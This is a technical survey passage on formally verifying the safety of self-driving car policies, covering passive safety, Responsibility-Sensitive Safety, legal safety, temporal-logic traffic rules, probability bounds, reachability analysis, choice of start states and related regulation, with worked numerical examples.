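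The main objection is that the car may stop anywhere, including just around a blind corner where an approaching driver can't brake in time. Mitsch and colleagues describe such a robot as going "kamikaze". They propose passive friendly safety, which requires the robot to leave others enough room to stop as well. If an obstacle reacts within τ seconds and brakes at b₀ or more, the required distance increases by τV + V²/(2b₀). With a reaction time of one second and braking of 5 m/s², the car in the car park needs another 7.5 m, or 16.4 m in total. If the other driver has this room and still doesn't stop, the collision is the other driver's fault.

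The stricter property also changes which start states make sense. Under passive safety the car can start from any state in which it is at rest, but a parked car with another vehicle approaching it fast may violate passive friendly safety before the policy has made a decision. Mitsch and colleagues therefore require enough distance at the start.

Passive safety can also be too strict, because it requires the robot to stop when an obstacle comes close behind it, even if the robot could safely drive away. Mitsch and colleagues therefore introduce passive orientation safety. Under this property, contact with an obstacle that the robot's sensors can't see is not a violation, provided the robot stayed within the area it could observe. This suits roads with lanes, where drivers are expected to keep their distance from the vehicle in front.

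### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) requires only that a car never cause an accident. The paper, by researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, considers a car in a middle lane of a busy motorway with other cars on every side. Nothing the car does, including stopping, can ensure that none of them hits it, and a policy that had to avoid this situation would have to keep the car parked.

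The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model expresses the legal duty to take reasonable care as formulas. It builds on five common-sense rules: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

The rule about hitting someone from behind leads to a minimum distance. The car in front may brake suddenly, at up to a certain limit. The car behind takes ρ seconds to respond and, in the worst case, accelerates during that time, after which it brakes until it stops. If vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, the rear car needs a gap of

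d = vᵣρ + ½·a_acc·ρ² + (vᵣ + ρ·a_acc)²/(2·a_min) − v_f²/(2·a_max),

or zero if this is negative. The rear car accelerates at no more than a_acc and then brakes at a_min or more, while the front car brakes at no more than a_max.

In the example from the discussion of traffic assumptions, two cars travel at 20 m/s, the rear car can brake at 6 m/s² and the front car at 8 m/s², and the response time is half a second. The minimum gap was 18.3 m, assuming the rear car held its speed until it braked. RSS also allows the rear car to accelerate while it responds. If it accelerates at 3 m/s², the minimum gap becomes 10 + 0.375 + 38.5 − 25 ≈ 23.9 m.

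In RSS, a gap below this minimum is dangerous, and the rear car must then make the "proper response". For the first ρ seconds it may do anything except accelerate harder than a_acc. After that, it must brake at a_min or more until the danger has passed, and if it stops in that time it must stay stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always does this never hits the car in front, assuming that the front car never reverses or brakes harder than a_max. The gap is safe before a danger begins, and the formula leaves just enough room to stop. Once the danger has passed, the gap is safe again, so the same argument covers the next danger. If every driver followed the rules and the assumptions held, there would be no accidents.

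Whether the car is to blame depends on what it has done since the danger began, not only on its position and speed. A reachability check can therefore add to the state a clock that measures how long the gap has been too short. The unsafe set then includes states in which the clock has passed ρ and the moving car is braking at less than a_min, as well as states in which the car accelerates too much before the clock reaches ρ. The check detects failures to respond, and the induction proof shows that without such failures the car never hits the one in front.

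*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study in formally verifying RSS, describes the rules as a control envelope. At a safe distance, the car may use any acceleration within its limits; otherwise, it must make the proper response. This form should suit the approach of Teuber and colleagues, who prove a rule once and then check that a network's individual decisions obey it.

Because traffic also moves sideways, *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) defines a situation between two vehicles as dangerous only if both the lengthwise and the sideways distances are too short. Two cars side by side in neighbouring lanes are therefore not in danger as long as the sideways gap is large enough. When several vehicles are nearby, the car calculates the highest acceleration that each one permits and uses the lowest of these values.

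The values of a_max and the other limits are a compromise between safety and traffic flow. In the example, raising a_max from 8 to 10 m/s² increases the gap from 23.9 to 28.9 m. Without a limit, the rear car has to treat the front car as if it were stationary and leave 48.9 m, which would hold up dense traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values. If the front car then brakes harder than the agreed limit, the cars may collide, but the rear car is not at fault under RSS.

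*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) objects that conditions may change even when everyone has followed the rules. Suppose the rear car in the example drives onto ice, where it can brake and accelerate at no more than 2 m/s², while the front car is already back on a dry road. The minimum safe gap rises to 95.5 m, so the previous gap is no longer safe. If the car planned for ice everywhere, nobody would want to use it. The paper proposes dividing the driving conditions into small, strictly bounded regions and proving safety in each. This helps if the car knows which region it is in, but the car must also increase its distance before it enters a more slippery region.

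The proper response can also be a poor way to drive. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind the model, notes that this response may be bad for comfort and fuel consumption. Braking is sometimes unsafe, too. A survey table in Wang and Althoff's *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis* includes a learned policy for intersections that uses RSS to predict traffic. They list the policy as having no guarantee because it assumes that braking is always safe at intersections.

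### Legal safety and fallback manoeuvres

Pek and colleagues proposed legal safety in 2020. A car is legally safe if it never causes an accident, whatever the other road users do within the traffic rules. While driving, the car keeps computing a fallback manoeuvre that suits the current situation, rather than relying on a safe response fixed in advance.

Wang and Althoff apply this approach to a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The policy proposes a trajectory, and a safety layer then does the following:

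1. It computes the area that the other road users could occupy at each future step if they obey the traffic rules.
2. It checks whether the proposed trajectory stays clear of these areas and, if necessary, replaces it with the closest safe one.
3. It looks for a fail-safe trajectory that continues from there into an invariably safe set, a set of states from which the car can avoid collisions for an unlimited time.

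If the safety layer can't verify a new plan, the car follows the fail-safe trajectory it already has. A car that starts with a fail-safe trajectory therefore always has a safe option. The invariably safe set excludes states in which a collision is unavoidable, such as driving fast just in front of a wall. Wang and Althoff compute a somewhat smaller set, which can rule out safe manoeuvres but can't admit dangerous ones.

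A proof of legal safety applies to the policy and the safety layer together. Even if the network's output at every step would cause a crash, the layer would replace it and the car would still be safe. Determining whether the network drives safely on its own requires a separate check without the layer.

Other drivers may break the traffic rules they are assumed to follow. One could instead allow for everything their vehicles can physically do, but Wang and Althoff find such worst-case assumptions impractical over longer horizons. Predicting only the most likely behaviour doesn't solve the problem either, since drivers may do something else. *SanDRA*, which checks manoeuvres proposed by a language model, offers some protection by switching to a fail-safe plan when a wrong prediction leads to a critical situation. But if the other driver has already done something outside the assumed behaviour,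 that plan no longer comes with a guarantee.

*SanDRA* also uses a broader definition of legal safety, under which the car must not cause any traffic rule violation, even if no accident results. The program computes the states the car can reach while obeying the rules and avoiding everyone else, and approves a manoeuvre if this set is never empty during the planning period. But the set is an over-approximation, so it may contain only states the car can't reach lawfully, and a trajectory planner still has to find an actual path through it.

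### Traffic rules in temporal logic

A program can only check traffic rules that are written in a precise form, such as temporal logic, which has symbols for statements about sequences of states. The operator G means "at every step" and F means "at some step", so a speed limit becomes G(v ≤ v_max) and "the car eventually changes lane" becomes F(in the new lane). *SanDRA* translates both the traffic rules and the proposed manoeuvre into such formulas and checks them together.

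A single state shows whether a car is breaking the speed limit, so states that violate the limit can be added directly to the unsafe set. Many other rules depend on the past. If a car must wait at a stop sign for three seconds, its current position and speed don't show whether it has waited long enough. The model then needs a timer and a yes-or-no variable that records a violation, like the "crashed" variable for driving through walls. At 20 steps a second, the timer takes 61 values, from 0 to 60, so it multiplies the number of states by up to 61.

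This conversion works for rules that forbid something. No finite path can break a rule that requires something to happen eventually, and the goal in a reach-avoid property has the same problem. *SanDRA* avoids it by interpreting its formulas over a fixed planning period, so that F ("eventually") means "before the period ends".

Some temporal logics also measure the margin by which a car obeys or breaks a rule. In Signal Temporal Logic, a car that never exceeds 27 m/s under a limit of 30 m/s has a robustness of 3, and one that reaches 32 m/s has a robustness of −2. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) proposes that regulators use such scores to assess policies whose inner workings they can't inspect, and tests the idea on a Mario Kart racing game and a small wheeled robot. After retraining guided by these scores, the rate at which the policies satisfied six rules rose by an average of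 43.8%.

These are test results, not proofs, and they depend on how the scores are combined. If 99 runs score 3 and one scores −20, the total is still a high 277, even though one run went badly wrong. Sakano and colleagues therefore also report the worst score and the average score of the runs that broke the rule. A worst score far below this average is one of the warning signs they suggest for rare but severe failures. But if only one run breaks the rule, the two numbers are equal and the warning doesn't appear, so it is best to check the worst score directly.

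Traffic rules sometimes conflict with good driving. If a broken-down lorry blocks the lane, a car that may never cross a solid line has to wait behind it. Sakano and colleagues let regulators give some rules more weight than others, and *SanDRA* aims for manoeuvres that are safe and "where possible" lawful. A weighted score can help compare policies, but a proof requires a definite rule for when the car may cross the line.

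### Probability bounds and the worst start state

All the properties so far can be relaxed to allow a small probability of failure. This makes sense when chance events could make even the best policy violate the property, as when an acceleration in Racetrack fails at random.

*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) defines a probabilistic safety property as a triple (φ₀, φᵤ, p), where φ₀ describes the start states, φᵤ describes the unsafe states, and p is the highest acceptable probability of reaching an unsafe state. Some events in the model have known probabilities, and the rest are assumed to turn out as badly as possible for the car. A policy is safe if, from every start state, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most p even in this worst case. When p = 0, this is the ordinary definition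 of safety.

The adversary addresses the objection that probabilistic models depend on how often other drivers do certain things, which nobody knows. If we know how often an acceleration fails but not when another driver will brake, we can assign a probability to the failure and let the adversary choose when the driver brakes. The proof then doesn't depend on guesses about drivers, although it may be stricter than necessary.

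A bound on the crash probability from the worst start state is a much stronger claim than a bound on the average. Suppose a policy crashes with a probability of 0.1% from 999 start states and 60% from one other. The average is about 0.16%, so the policy meets an average limit of 1%. It fails the same limit for the worst start state, and anyone who regularly starts from there will crash on most of those drives.

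The average also depends on how often each start state occurs, which the start condition doesn't specify. If the car begins in the bad state on half its trips, the probability of a crash is about 30%. A bound for the worst start state holds however often the car starts from each state. Adding thousands of easy start states would lower the average without making the policy any safer, but it wouldn't lower this bound.

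To find the worst start state, a program has to add up, for each start state, the probabilities of the crash paths that begin there. Suppose two start states each lead to a crash with a probability of 30%, along different paths. A program that treats them as one abstract state may arrive at 60%, although no real start state exceeds 30%. Vinzent and colleagues check for this error and split the abstract state when they find it. Their experiments, discussed in a later section, show that bounds on the crash probability take a lot of computation to prove.

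Žikelić and colleagues combine a reach-avoid property with a probability bound, requiring that the car reach its goal safely with at least a given probability from every start state. For a probability of 99%, they look for a function that assigns a non-negative number to each state. The number must be at most 1 in every start state and at least 100 in every unsafe state. Until the car reaches the goal or a state with a number of 100 or more, the number must fall on average by at least a fixed amount at each step. By a classical theorem, a non-negative quantity that starts at 1 or less and never rises on average has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100. Since the number can't keep falling forever, the car reaches the goal in all other cases.

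Other learning methods only keep the expected cost of violations below a limit. Žikelić and colleagues consider these methods less suitable for safety-critical systems, since the average can be low even when some runs go badly wrong.

A probability bound needs a time limit or a task that ends. If a car has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash in every hour, independent of earlier hours, then the probability of a crash within a million hours is about 63%, and over unlimited time it is 100%. For driving without a fixed end, a rate per hour is more meaningful. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the rate for human drivers at one fatal accident per million hours and think that society will expect self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer.

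Test drives are a poor way to establish such a rate. A car with one fatal accident per million hours has about a 37% chance of completing a million test hours without one, so the test could easily fail to distinguish it from a car that never crashes. Demonstrating the thousandfold improvement would take about 30 billion miles, and engineers would have to start again after every change to the driving software. A proof avoids this driving, but it depends on the probabilities in the model, which have to come from data.

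The table compares the properties, assuming that the model is correct:

| Property | What a proof establishes | What it leaves out | Extra modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collision | The car never touches anything | Whether it gets anywhere, and who is to blame for a counterexample | None |
| Reach-avoid | The car reaches its goal without a collision on the way | What happens after the goal | Goal states, a progress measure or deadline, and limits on how others may block the way |
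| Passive safety | The car is at rest in any collision | Stopping in dangerous places | Maximum speed of others |
| Passive friendly safety | The car also leaves others room to stop | Others who fail to use that room | Reaction time and braking of others |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | The car always keeps its distance or responds properly, so it causes no accident | Braking beyond the assumed limits and sudden changes in the road surface | Agreed limits and a clock for the response time |
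| Legal safety | The car and its safety layer cause no accident if others obey the rules | Rule-breaking by others, and how the policy drives without the layer | Traffic rules for others and a fallback manoeuvre at every step |
| Traffic rules in temporal logic | The car obeys the listed rules | Collisions that break none of these rules | Precise rules, timers and an order of priority |
| Probability bound | From every start state, the probability of reaching an unsafe state is at most p | Which runs fail, and how severe the failures are | Probabilities for chance events and a time limit or an end to the task |

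## Start states from which the driving task can be solved

Verification requires a start set as well as a safety property. A car one metre from a wall and heading towards it at 100 km/h will crash under any policy, so a check that starts there cannot distinguish a good policy from a bad one. It therefore makes sense to include only states from which a good policy could succeed. But "could succeed" can mean several things, and these states are often hard to compute.

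### Four conditions that are easy to confuse

Let s be a possible start state and π the policy under test.

- s is not yet unsafe if it does not satisfy the unsafety condition φᵤ.
- s is avoidable if at least one policy can keep the car out of the unsafe set for ever when it starts from s. Otherwise s is unavoidable, and roboticists call it an inevitable collision state.
- s is solvable if at least one policy reaches the goal from s without entering the unsafe set on the way.
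- s is safe under π if π never takes the car from s into the unsafe set.

Temporal logic can express the difference between avoidable and solvable exactly. Besides G ("at every step"), it has an operator U ("until"). As Manganaris and colleagues define it, A U B requires B to become true at some step and A to hold at every step before that. A state is avoidable if some policy satisfies G(not unsafe), and solvable if some policy satisfies (not unsafe) U (goal and not unsafe). The second "not unsafe" is necessary because A U B does not require A to hold when B becomes true, so without it a car that hit a wall on the goal line would still satisfy the formula.

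If s is safe under π, then s is avoidable, because π itself stays out of the unsafe set. Every avoidable state is also not yet unsafe. Neither implication works in reverse, since a bad policy can crash where a better one would have stopped, and a car that has not yet crashed may have too little room to brake.

A state can be avoidable without being solvable. For example, a Racetrack map might have a three-by-three block of cells enclosed by walls, with the goal line outside. A car at rest in the block can stay at rest forever, so its state is avoidable, but no policy can take it to the goal.

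In Racetrack, solvable states are also avoidable because the game ends at the goal line. On a road, a solvable state may not be avoidable, since reaching the goal does not guarantee safety afterwards. In their drone racing paper *From Global to Local*, Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) point out that even an optimal policy for reaching a target may not keep the drone there. They therefore switch to a different controller once the drone arrives.

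Vinzent and Hoffmann use two different start conditions in their 2021 paper. They state the problem as whether a policy can reach an unsafe state from start states "known to be safe". "Safe" can't mean safe under the policy, since that is what verification has to establish, so it presumably means that the start state is not itself unsafe or that unsafe states can be avoided from it. Their formal definition requires neither and allows any start condition. In their experiment, they instead used start states from which the task can be solved.

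The main text doesn't explain how solvability was established, and whether a start state is solvable depends on the collision test. Under the end-point check, a car can escape from the pocket. Starting at rest in the middle cell, it speeds up to 1 and moves to the edge, then speeds up to 2 and lands beyond the wall. A start state therefore has to be solvable in the same model that the check uses.

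### The backward calculation

For a model with finitely many states, a short program finds all the avoidable ones:

1. Put every state that is not unsafe into a set W.
2. Remove from W each state from which every action leads outside W.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round removes nothing.

From each state left in W, at least one action leads to another state in W. A policy that always selects such an action stays in W forever, so these states are avoidable. The program removes a state only if every action leads to a crash or an already removed state, so the removed states are unavoidable. A backward search for a fixed policy instead marks a state as soon as the one action that policy selects leads to a marked state.

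One example is a car on a one-lane strip. Its state consists of the number of free cells ahead, g, from 0 to 34, and its speed, v, from 0 to 8, which gives 35 × 9 = 315 states. At each step the policy changes v by at most one, and the car then moves v cells. It crashes if the new v exceeds g.

In the first round, the program removes the 28 states in which the car hits the wall on its next move even with the hardest braking, because v − 1 exceeds g. One of them has g = 2 and v = 4. The second round removes 21 more, including the state with g = 6 and v = 5, from which braking takes the car four cells forward to g = 2 and v = 4, a state removed in the first round. The next five rounds remove 15, 10, 6, 3 and 1 states, and the eighth removes none. In total, the program removes 84 states, and the other 231 are avoidable.

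The braking distance from the corridor example confirms this. A car at speed v needs at least (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 cells to stop, so a state is avoidable exactly when g ≥ v(v − 1)/2.

| Speed v | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free cells needed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 21 | 28 |
| Avoidable states | 35 | 35 | 34 | 32 | 29 | 25 | 20 | 14 | 7 |

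If the program removes a state in round n, the car crashes from that state on step n under the best possible braking. The last state removed has g = 27 and v = 8, from which the car needs one more cell to stop and crashes on its seventh step. A program that stops after three rounds keeps this state, because its result contains every state from which the car can survive three steps.

To find the solvable states, the program starts with the goal states, adds every state from which at least one action leads into the set without a crash, and repeats until it finds no more. If the goal is to stop at the end of the strip, all 231 avoidable states are solvable, because the car can stop and then creep forward one cell at a time. If the goal is to stop exactly 10 cells before the end, only 144 are solvable. The car can't reverse, so if it has passed the mark or is going too fast to stop there, it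 can still stop safely but can't reach the goal.

When an action has several possible outcomes, a worst-case guarantee requires the program to keep a state only if some action leads into W under every permitted outcome. This stricter rule can empty the set quickly. If any change of speed on the strip may fail, with no limit on how often, the brakes might never work, and only the 35 states with v = 0 remain avoidable.

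When the probabilities are known, each state can be rated by the lowest crash probability any policy can achieve, rather than only by whether a crash can be avoided. Suppose each attempt to brake fails 10% of the time, independently of the others. A car with a speed of 1 and no free cell ahead then crashes with a probability of at least 10%. With one free cell, the car can try to brake twice, which lowers the minimum to 1%. If the crash limit is 1%, the start set can include the state with one free cell but not the state with none.

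### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability performs the same backward calculation for continuous variables, with a number in place of membership in W. Let ℓ(x) be a safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, that is negative in unsafe states. Starting from V₀ = ℓ, the program repeatedly computes

Vₖ₊₁(x) = min{ ℓ(x), maxₐ min_d Vₖ(f(x, a, d)) },

where f is the vehicle model, a is an action and d is a disturbance such as a gust of wind. Vₖ(x) is the smallest margin the car will have over the next k steps if the policy acts as well as possible and the disturbances as badly as possible. The car can stay safe for k steps from exactly those states where Vₖ(x) ≥ 0. As the time step shrinks towards zero, the recursion turns into a partial differential equation of the type that gives the method its name.

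On the strip, with g as the margin and no disturbances, the final value is V = g − v(v − 1)/2, which is the number of free cells left when the car stops. With 20 free cells, a car at speed 5 stops with 10 free cells left, while a car at speed 7 is one cell short.

Smith and colleagues use the counterpart for solvable states, which they call the reach-avoid set. They give each state two numbers: r, which is positive inside the target, and c, which is positive while the drone obeys the safety constraints. The value of a path at time t is the smaller of r at that time and the lowest c so far. The value of a start state is the highest that any policy can achieve at any time within the horizon. Take a path on which c is 5, 3, 1 and 2 at four successive moments, while r is −4, −2, 1 and 3. At the third moment, r is 1 and the lowest c so far is 1, so the value is 1 and the start state is solvable.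 If c had fallen to 0 at the second moment, nothing later on that path could have brought the value above 0. (Smith and colleagues also discount later moments, which doesn't change the sign.)

Conventional programs store V at the points of a grid and visit every point in each round, so each additional variable multiplies the memory and computation needed. At 100 points per variable, the position and speed of a car in a lane need 10,000 points. A car on a plane, with two coordinates, a heading and a speed, needs 100 million. The six-variable vehicle model in *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2025) adds sideways speed and rate of turn, and would need 10¹² points, or four terabytes of memory at four bytes each. For the twelve variables in Smith and colleagues' drone race, even a coarse grid with 20 points per variable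 would need about 4 × 10¹⁵ points.

Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to approximate V. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, do this for sudden obstacles on slippery roads. Their unsafe set includes loss of stability as well as collisions, because a manoeuvre that avoids the obstacle may still send the car into a spin. They learn V from recordings of a real car driving at its limits, then use it to penalise dangerous states when they train the driving policy. In simulation and on a real vehicle, the resulting policy reached its goal more often than the methods they compared it with. Their wider unsafe set leaves fewer states from which the car can avoid failure. For example, it rules out a state in which the car can't avoid skidding on an empty road, although the car would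 hit nothing.

The definitions of Jiang and colleagues also show how much it matters whether the disturbance or the controls are chosen first. They call a state dangerous if some disturbance defeats every sequence of controls. In the remaining states, for each disturbance, some sequence of controls works. But their formula for these states is stricter because it requires a single sequence that works against all disturbances.

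Suppose an obstacle is about to move left or right, leaving room for the car to pass on the other side. Each move can be avoided with a suitable steering plan, but no single plan fixed in advance works for both. A policy that reacts to the obstacle's motion falls between the two definitions, since it succeeds if it detects the move early enough. The recursion above models such a policy by choosing a new action at every step.

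A learned V comes without a guarantee, and Smith and colleagues warn that its errors can make unsafe states look safe. To correct for this, they draw pairs of nearby start states, apply the same controls to both and record how far apart the two paths drift. They then reduce the computed margins by the largest amount that such a drift could change them, and certify only the states whose value remains at or above zero. The number of pairs they need is

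N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d).

Here d is the number of unknowns, which is 1 because the only quantity to estimate is the drift at a given time step. With ε = 0.01 and β = 0.001, about 1,600 pairs give 99.9% confidence that at most 1% of further pairs would drift beyond the recorded maximum. The number of pairs needed does not grow with the number of state variables.

The guarantee concerns the share of random draws, however, so the certified set can still contain individual unsafe states. Applying the same controls to both states is enough to show that the second is solvable, since any successful controls will do, but it doesn't show that the learned policy would choose those controls there. The method also leaves out some good states, and Smith and colleagues recover some of these by resampling near the edge of the certified set during the flight.

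### Drivable area

A forward calculation can determine whether a car's present state is avoidable without mapping all avoidable states, which is enough for a car on the road. The program computes every state the car could enter in one step under any permitted action, deletes those in which it would touch an obstacle or leave the road, and continues from the rest. The positions that remain at each step form the drivable area. If no states remain, the start state is unavoidable. The planner *SanDRA* uses this kind of calculation to approve or reject manoeuvres.

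If a car starts on the strip with 20 free cells and a speed of 7, only one state without a crash remains after five steps, with a speed of 2 and no free cells. After six steps none remains, so a horizon of five steps would be too short to reveal the crash.

Such programs often treat the car as a point and compute its lengthwise and sideways motion separately, because two problems with two variables each take much less computation than one with four. But separate limits on braking and steering let the modelled car do both at full strength at once, which real tyres can't do. The computed area is therefore an over-approximation. For fixed obstacles, a crash is unavoidable if the area is empty, but the car may be unable to escape even if it isn't.

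In traffic, an empty drivable area may not prove that the task is unsolvable from a given start state. Fan and colleagues observe that conservative assumptions overestimate risk and can rule out every route even when a feasible one exists.

Their own method speeds up the calculation by training a network on cases that a conventional reachability program has solved. They describe each set by 12 numbers, a midpoint and a half-width for each of the six variables, whereas a more precise format takes on the order of 100,000. Unlike the drivable area, the method checks only one proposed control, with small variations, against everything the surrounding vehicles may do within set limits. If that control fails, a collision may still be avoidable from the same state, since a different control might work.

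### Too many start states, or too few

If the start set contains all 315 states of the strip, every policy fails the check, because 84 of those states lead to a crash whatever the policy does. The counterexample is genuine, but developers can't fix it by changing the policy. A test that draws start states evenly from the 315 would report a crash rate of at least 26.7% even for a perfect policy. In a probabilistic check, the crash probability from the worst start state would be 100% for every policy.

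This mistake is easy to make because people like to write start conditions as one range per variable. For example, ranges of 10 to 20 free cells and speeds of 3 to 6 include a car at speed 6 with 10 free cells, which needs 15 to stop. Narrower ranges avoid the problem but leave out some avoidable states. The largest block of avoidable states that two ranges can describe, speeds up to 5 with at least 10 free cells, contains 150 states and omits the other 81.

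A proof for those 150 states also covers any state that the policy reaches from them, so it may cover some of the 81. The policy might crash the car from one of the others, and the check would not detect it. That matters if something other than the policy, such as a software restart while the car is moving, can put the car in such a state.

If the start set includes a state from which failure is unavoidable, verification produces a counterexample, and someone can then calculate whether any policy could have avoided failure from that state. Wrongly leaving out a start state is harder to discover because it produces no counterexample. When we know only approximately which states allow failure to be avoided, we should therefore err towards including too many start states in a safety proof, even though we will have to sort through some unhelpful counterexamples.

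Selecting only solvable states also excludes some avoidable ones, such as those in the walled pocket. Excluding them is right for a reach-avoid property, which no policy can satisfy from there, but wrong for "no collision", because a policy that drives into the pocket's wall could have stayed still. The difference mattered little in Vinzent and Hoffmann's timing experiment, but anyone who wants to certify a policy as collision-free should start from avoidable states instead.

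A single threshold on time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, also can't separate the avoidable states from the others, because a faster car needs more time to stop. On the strip, a car at speed 8 with 27 free cells has almost 3.4 steps before it reaches the wall and can't stop in time, while a car at speed 2 with one free cell has only half a step and can. Jiang and colleagues raise a similar objection to safety criteria based only on the present moment.

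Such measures still work reasonably well for monitoring traffic. The European Commission tested two of them on recorded driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. Time to collision scored 0.832 and distance to the vehicle in front scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

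### Ideal controllers, delayed controllers and human drivers

The backward calculation assumes an ideal driver who knows the state exactly and acts at once. Real brakes take time to respond, and people take longer. If the car on the strip has to hold its speed for one or two steps before it can brake, the avoidable states shrink as follows:

| Steps before braking begins | Free cells needed at speed v | Avoidable states |
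|---|---|---|
| 0 | v(v − 1)/2 | 231 |
| 1 | v(v + 1)/2 | 196 |
| 2 | v(v + 3)/2 | 168 |

If the check includes a delay but the developers chose the start states without it, the start set contains states that no policy can handle. For a delay of one step, there are 35 such states. In a full model of the delay, each state must also include the command that has been sent to the brakes but not yet applied. On the strip, this command can be any of three accelerations, so the number of states rises from 315 to 945.

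Regulators tend to ask whether a careful human driver would have avoided the crash. Given a model of that driver, this is easier to compute than whether the crash was physically avoidable, because the model is itself a policy. The program runs it from the start state and checks whether it crashes, instead of searching through all possible policies. If the modelled driver stays safe, a crash is avoidable from that start state, provided that the automated car can brake and steer at least as well as the model assumes.

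UN Regulation 157 takes this approach for automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car in certain traffic environments while a human remains ready to take over. Highways News described it as the first binding international regulation for this level of automation, due to enter into force in January 2021. Its first performance model represents an attentive driver. When another car cuts in, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². If the other car is 10 m/s slower, the gap shrinks by 11.5 m before the driver brakes and by another 6.6 m during braking. The driver can therefore avoid a collision only if the gap was at least 18.1 m, or somewhat more if we include the time the brakes take to reach full force.

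The regulation later gained a second driver model, which uses fuzzy logic to grade how risky a situation is. The modelled driver begins to brake gently before the danger becomes acute and so avoids some collisions that the first can't. Judging a single state misses the effect of this earlier braking, because a driver who slowed down early would never have entered the state from which a driver who brakes late can't stop. If the start set is based on a careful driver, its states should therefore come before the moment when that driver would have reacted.

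ISO 34502, a 2022 international standard for scenario-based testing of automated driving, requires the automated system to avoid collisions in scenarios that are both reasonably foreseeable and preventable. A scenario is reasonably foreseeable if one can expect it to occur in traffic, and preventable if a competent and careful driver would avoid the crash. In a reachability check, foreseeability limits the start states and the behaviour of other road users, and preventability then removes the cases that the driver model can't handle.

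A human benchmark is a lenient way to choose start states. On the strip, there are 63 states from which the ideal controller can avoid a crash but a driver who needs two steps to react cannot. A policy could crash from all 63 and still match the human. For a machine that reacts faster than people, checking these states as well and reporting them separately would be more informative.

A January 2026 draft of the newer UN rules for fully automated driving requires a system to perform "at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, 2026). The draft does not prescribe a driver model. It relies on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough, and sets no single performance threshold (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*,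 2026).

The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the rules on 24 June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that the rules have two identical versions. One belongs to a 1958 agreement, which lets a vehicle produced in one member country be sold in the others without further controls. The United States, Canada and China voted for the other version, which belongs to a 1998 agreement without mutual recognition.

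The June vote did not bring the 1958 version into force. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object to the draft, provisionally numbered Regulation 185. Unless more than one-fifth of them object, it will be considered adopted and enter into force on the same date, probably in late January 2027.

There is still no settled way for a manufacturer to demonstrate the human standard. In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed that manufacturers explain how they determine and apply it (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). The proposal allows both comparisons with a reference driver and approaches based on behaviour. The guidance is still a draft and may be adopted in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). In October, Japan also suggested examining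 whether systems in which a single AI model performs the whole driving task need their own requirements. For now, two manufacturers could apply the same standard with different driver models and arrive at different start sets, so a safety proof based on human ability must include the assumed reaction time and braking strength.

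## How start states and unsafe states set the cost of the search

The start set and the unsafe set also affect how long a check takes. A forward search has to examine everything the car can reach from the start states, so its running time depends directly on the start set. The unsafe set affects the running time only if the program uses it to decide when to stop, where to search first or how to group the states. Vinzent and Hoffmann used it for none of these purposes in their 2021 Racetrack experiment, but most later methods use it for at least one.

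### Many start states and many outcomes

The amount of computation the search takes depends on the network, the number of start states, and how many states the car can reach from each one when actions have several possible outcomes. *Deep Statistical Model Checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2020) uses statistical model checking, a sampling method that works well even when there are many outcomes.

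The number of runs needed does not depend on how many outcomes an action has or how many states the car can reach. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality,

n ≥ ln(2/β) / (2ε²)

runs from one start state are enough to estimate its crash probability to within ε with confidence 1 − β. For an error of at most one percentage point with 99% confidence, that is 26,492 runs, whether each acceleration has two possible outcomes or twenty.

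But those runs cover only one start state. A thousand start states need about 26.5 million runs, and the 50,820 states of the Racetrack model discussed earlier would need more than 1.3 billion. Drawing a new start state at random for every run keeps the total at 26,492, but it estimates only the average crash probability over the start set, not the probability from the worst start state.

Vinzent and Hoffmann left out the random failures and looked for a method that can handle a large set of start states without listing each one.

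### How policy predicate abstraction works

Their method, policy predicate abstraction, does its work once per group of states rather than once per state. The one-lane strip from the discussion of avoidable states can show how. The state consists of the number of free cells ahead, g, and the speed, v, and there are 315 states in all. The method then proceeds as follows:

1. Choose some predicates, such as "g ≥ 10" and "v ≥ 4". Each combination of answers defines an abstract state, so these two predicates sort the 315 states into four groups.
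2. Use a constraint solver to find every group that contains at least one start state, and put these groups on a list.
3. Take a group A from the list. For each action a and each group B, ask the solver whether A contains a state in which the network selects a and from which the car lands in B. If so, add B to the list unless it has been there before.
4. Repeat step 3 until the list is empty.
5. If none of the groups found contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe.

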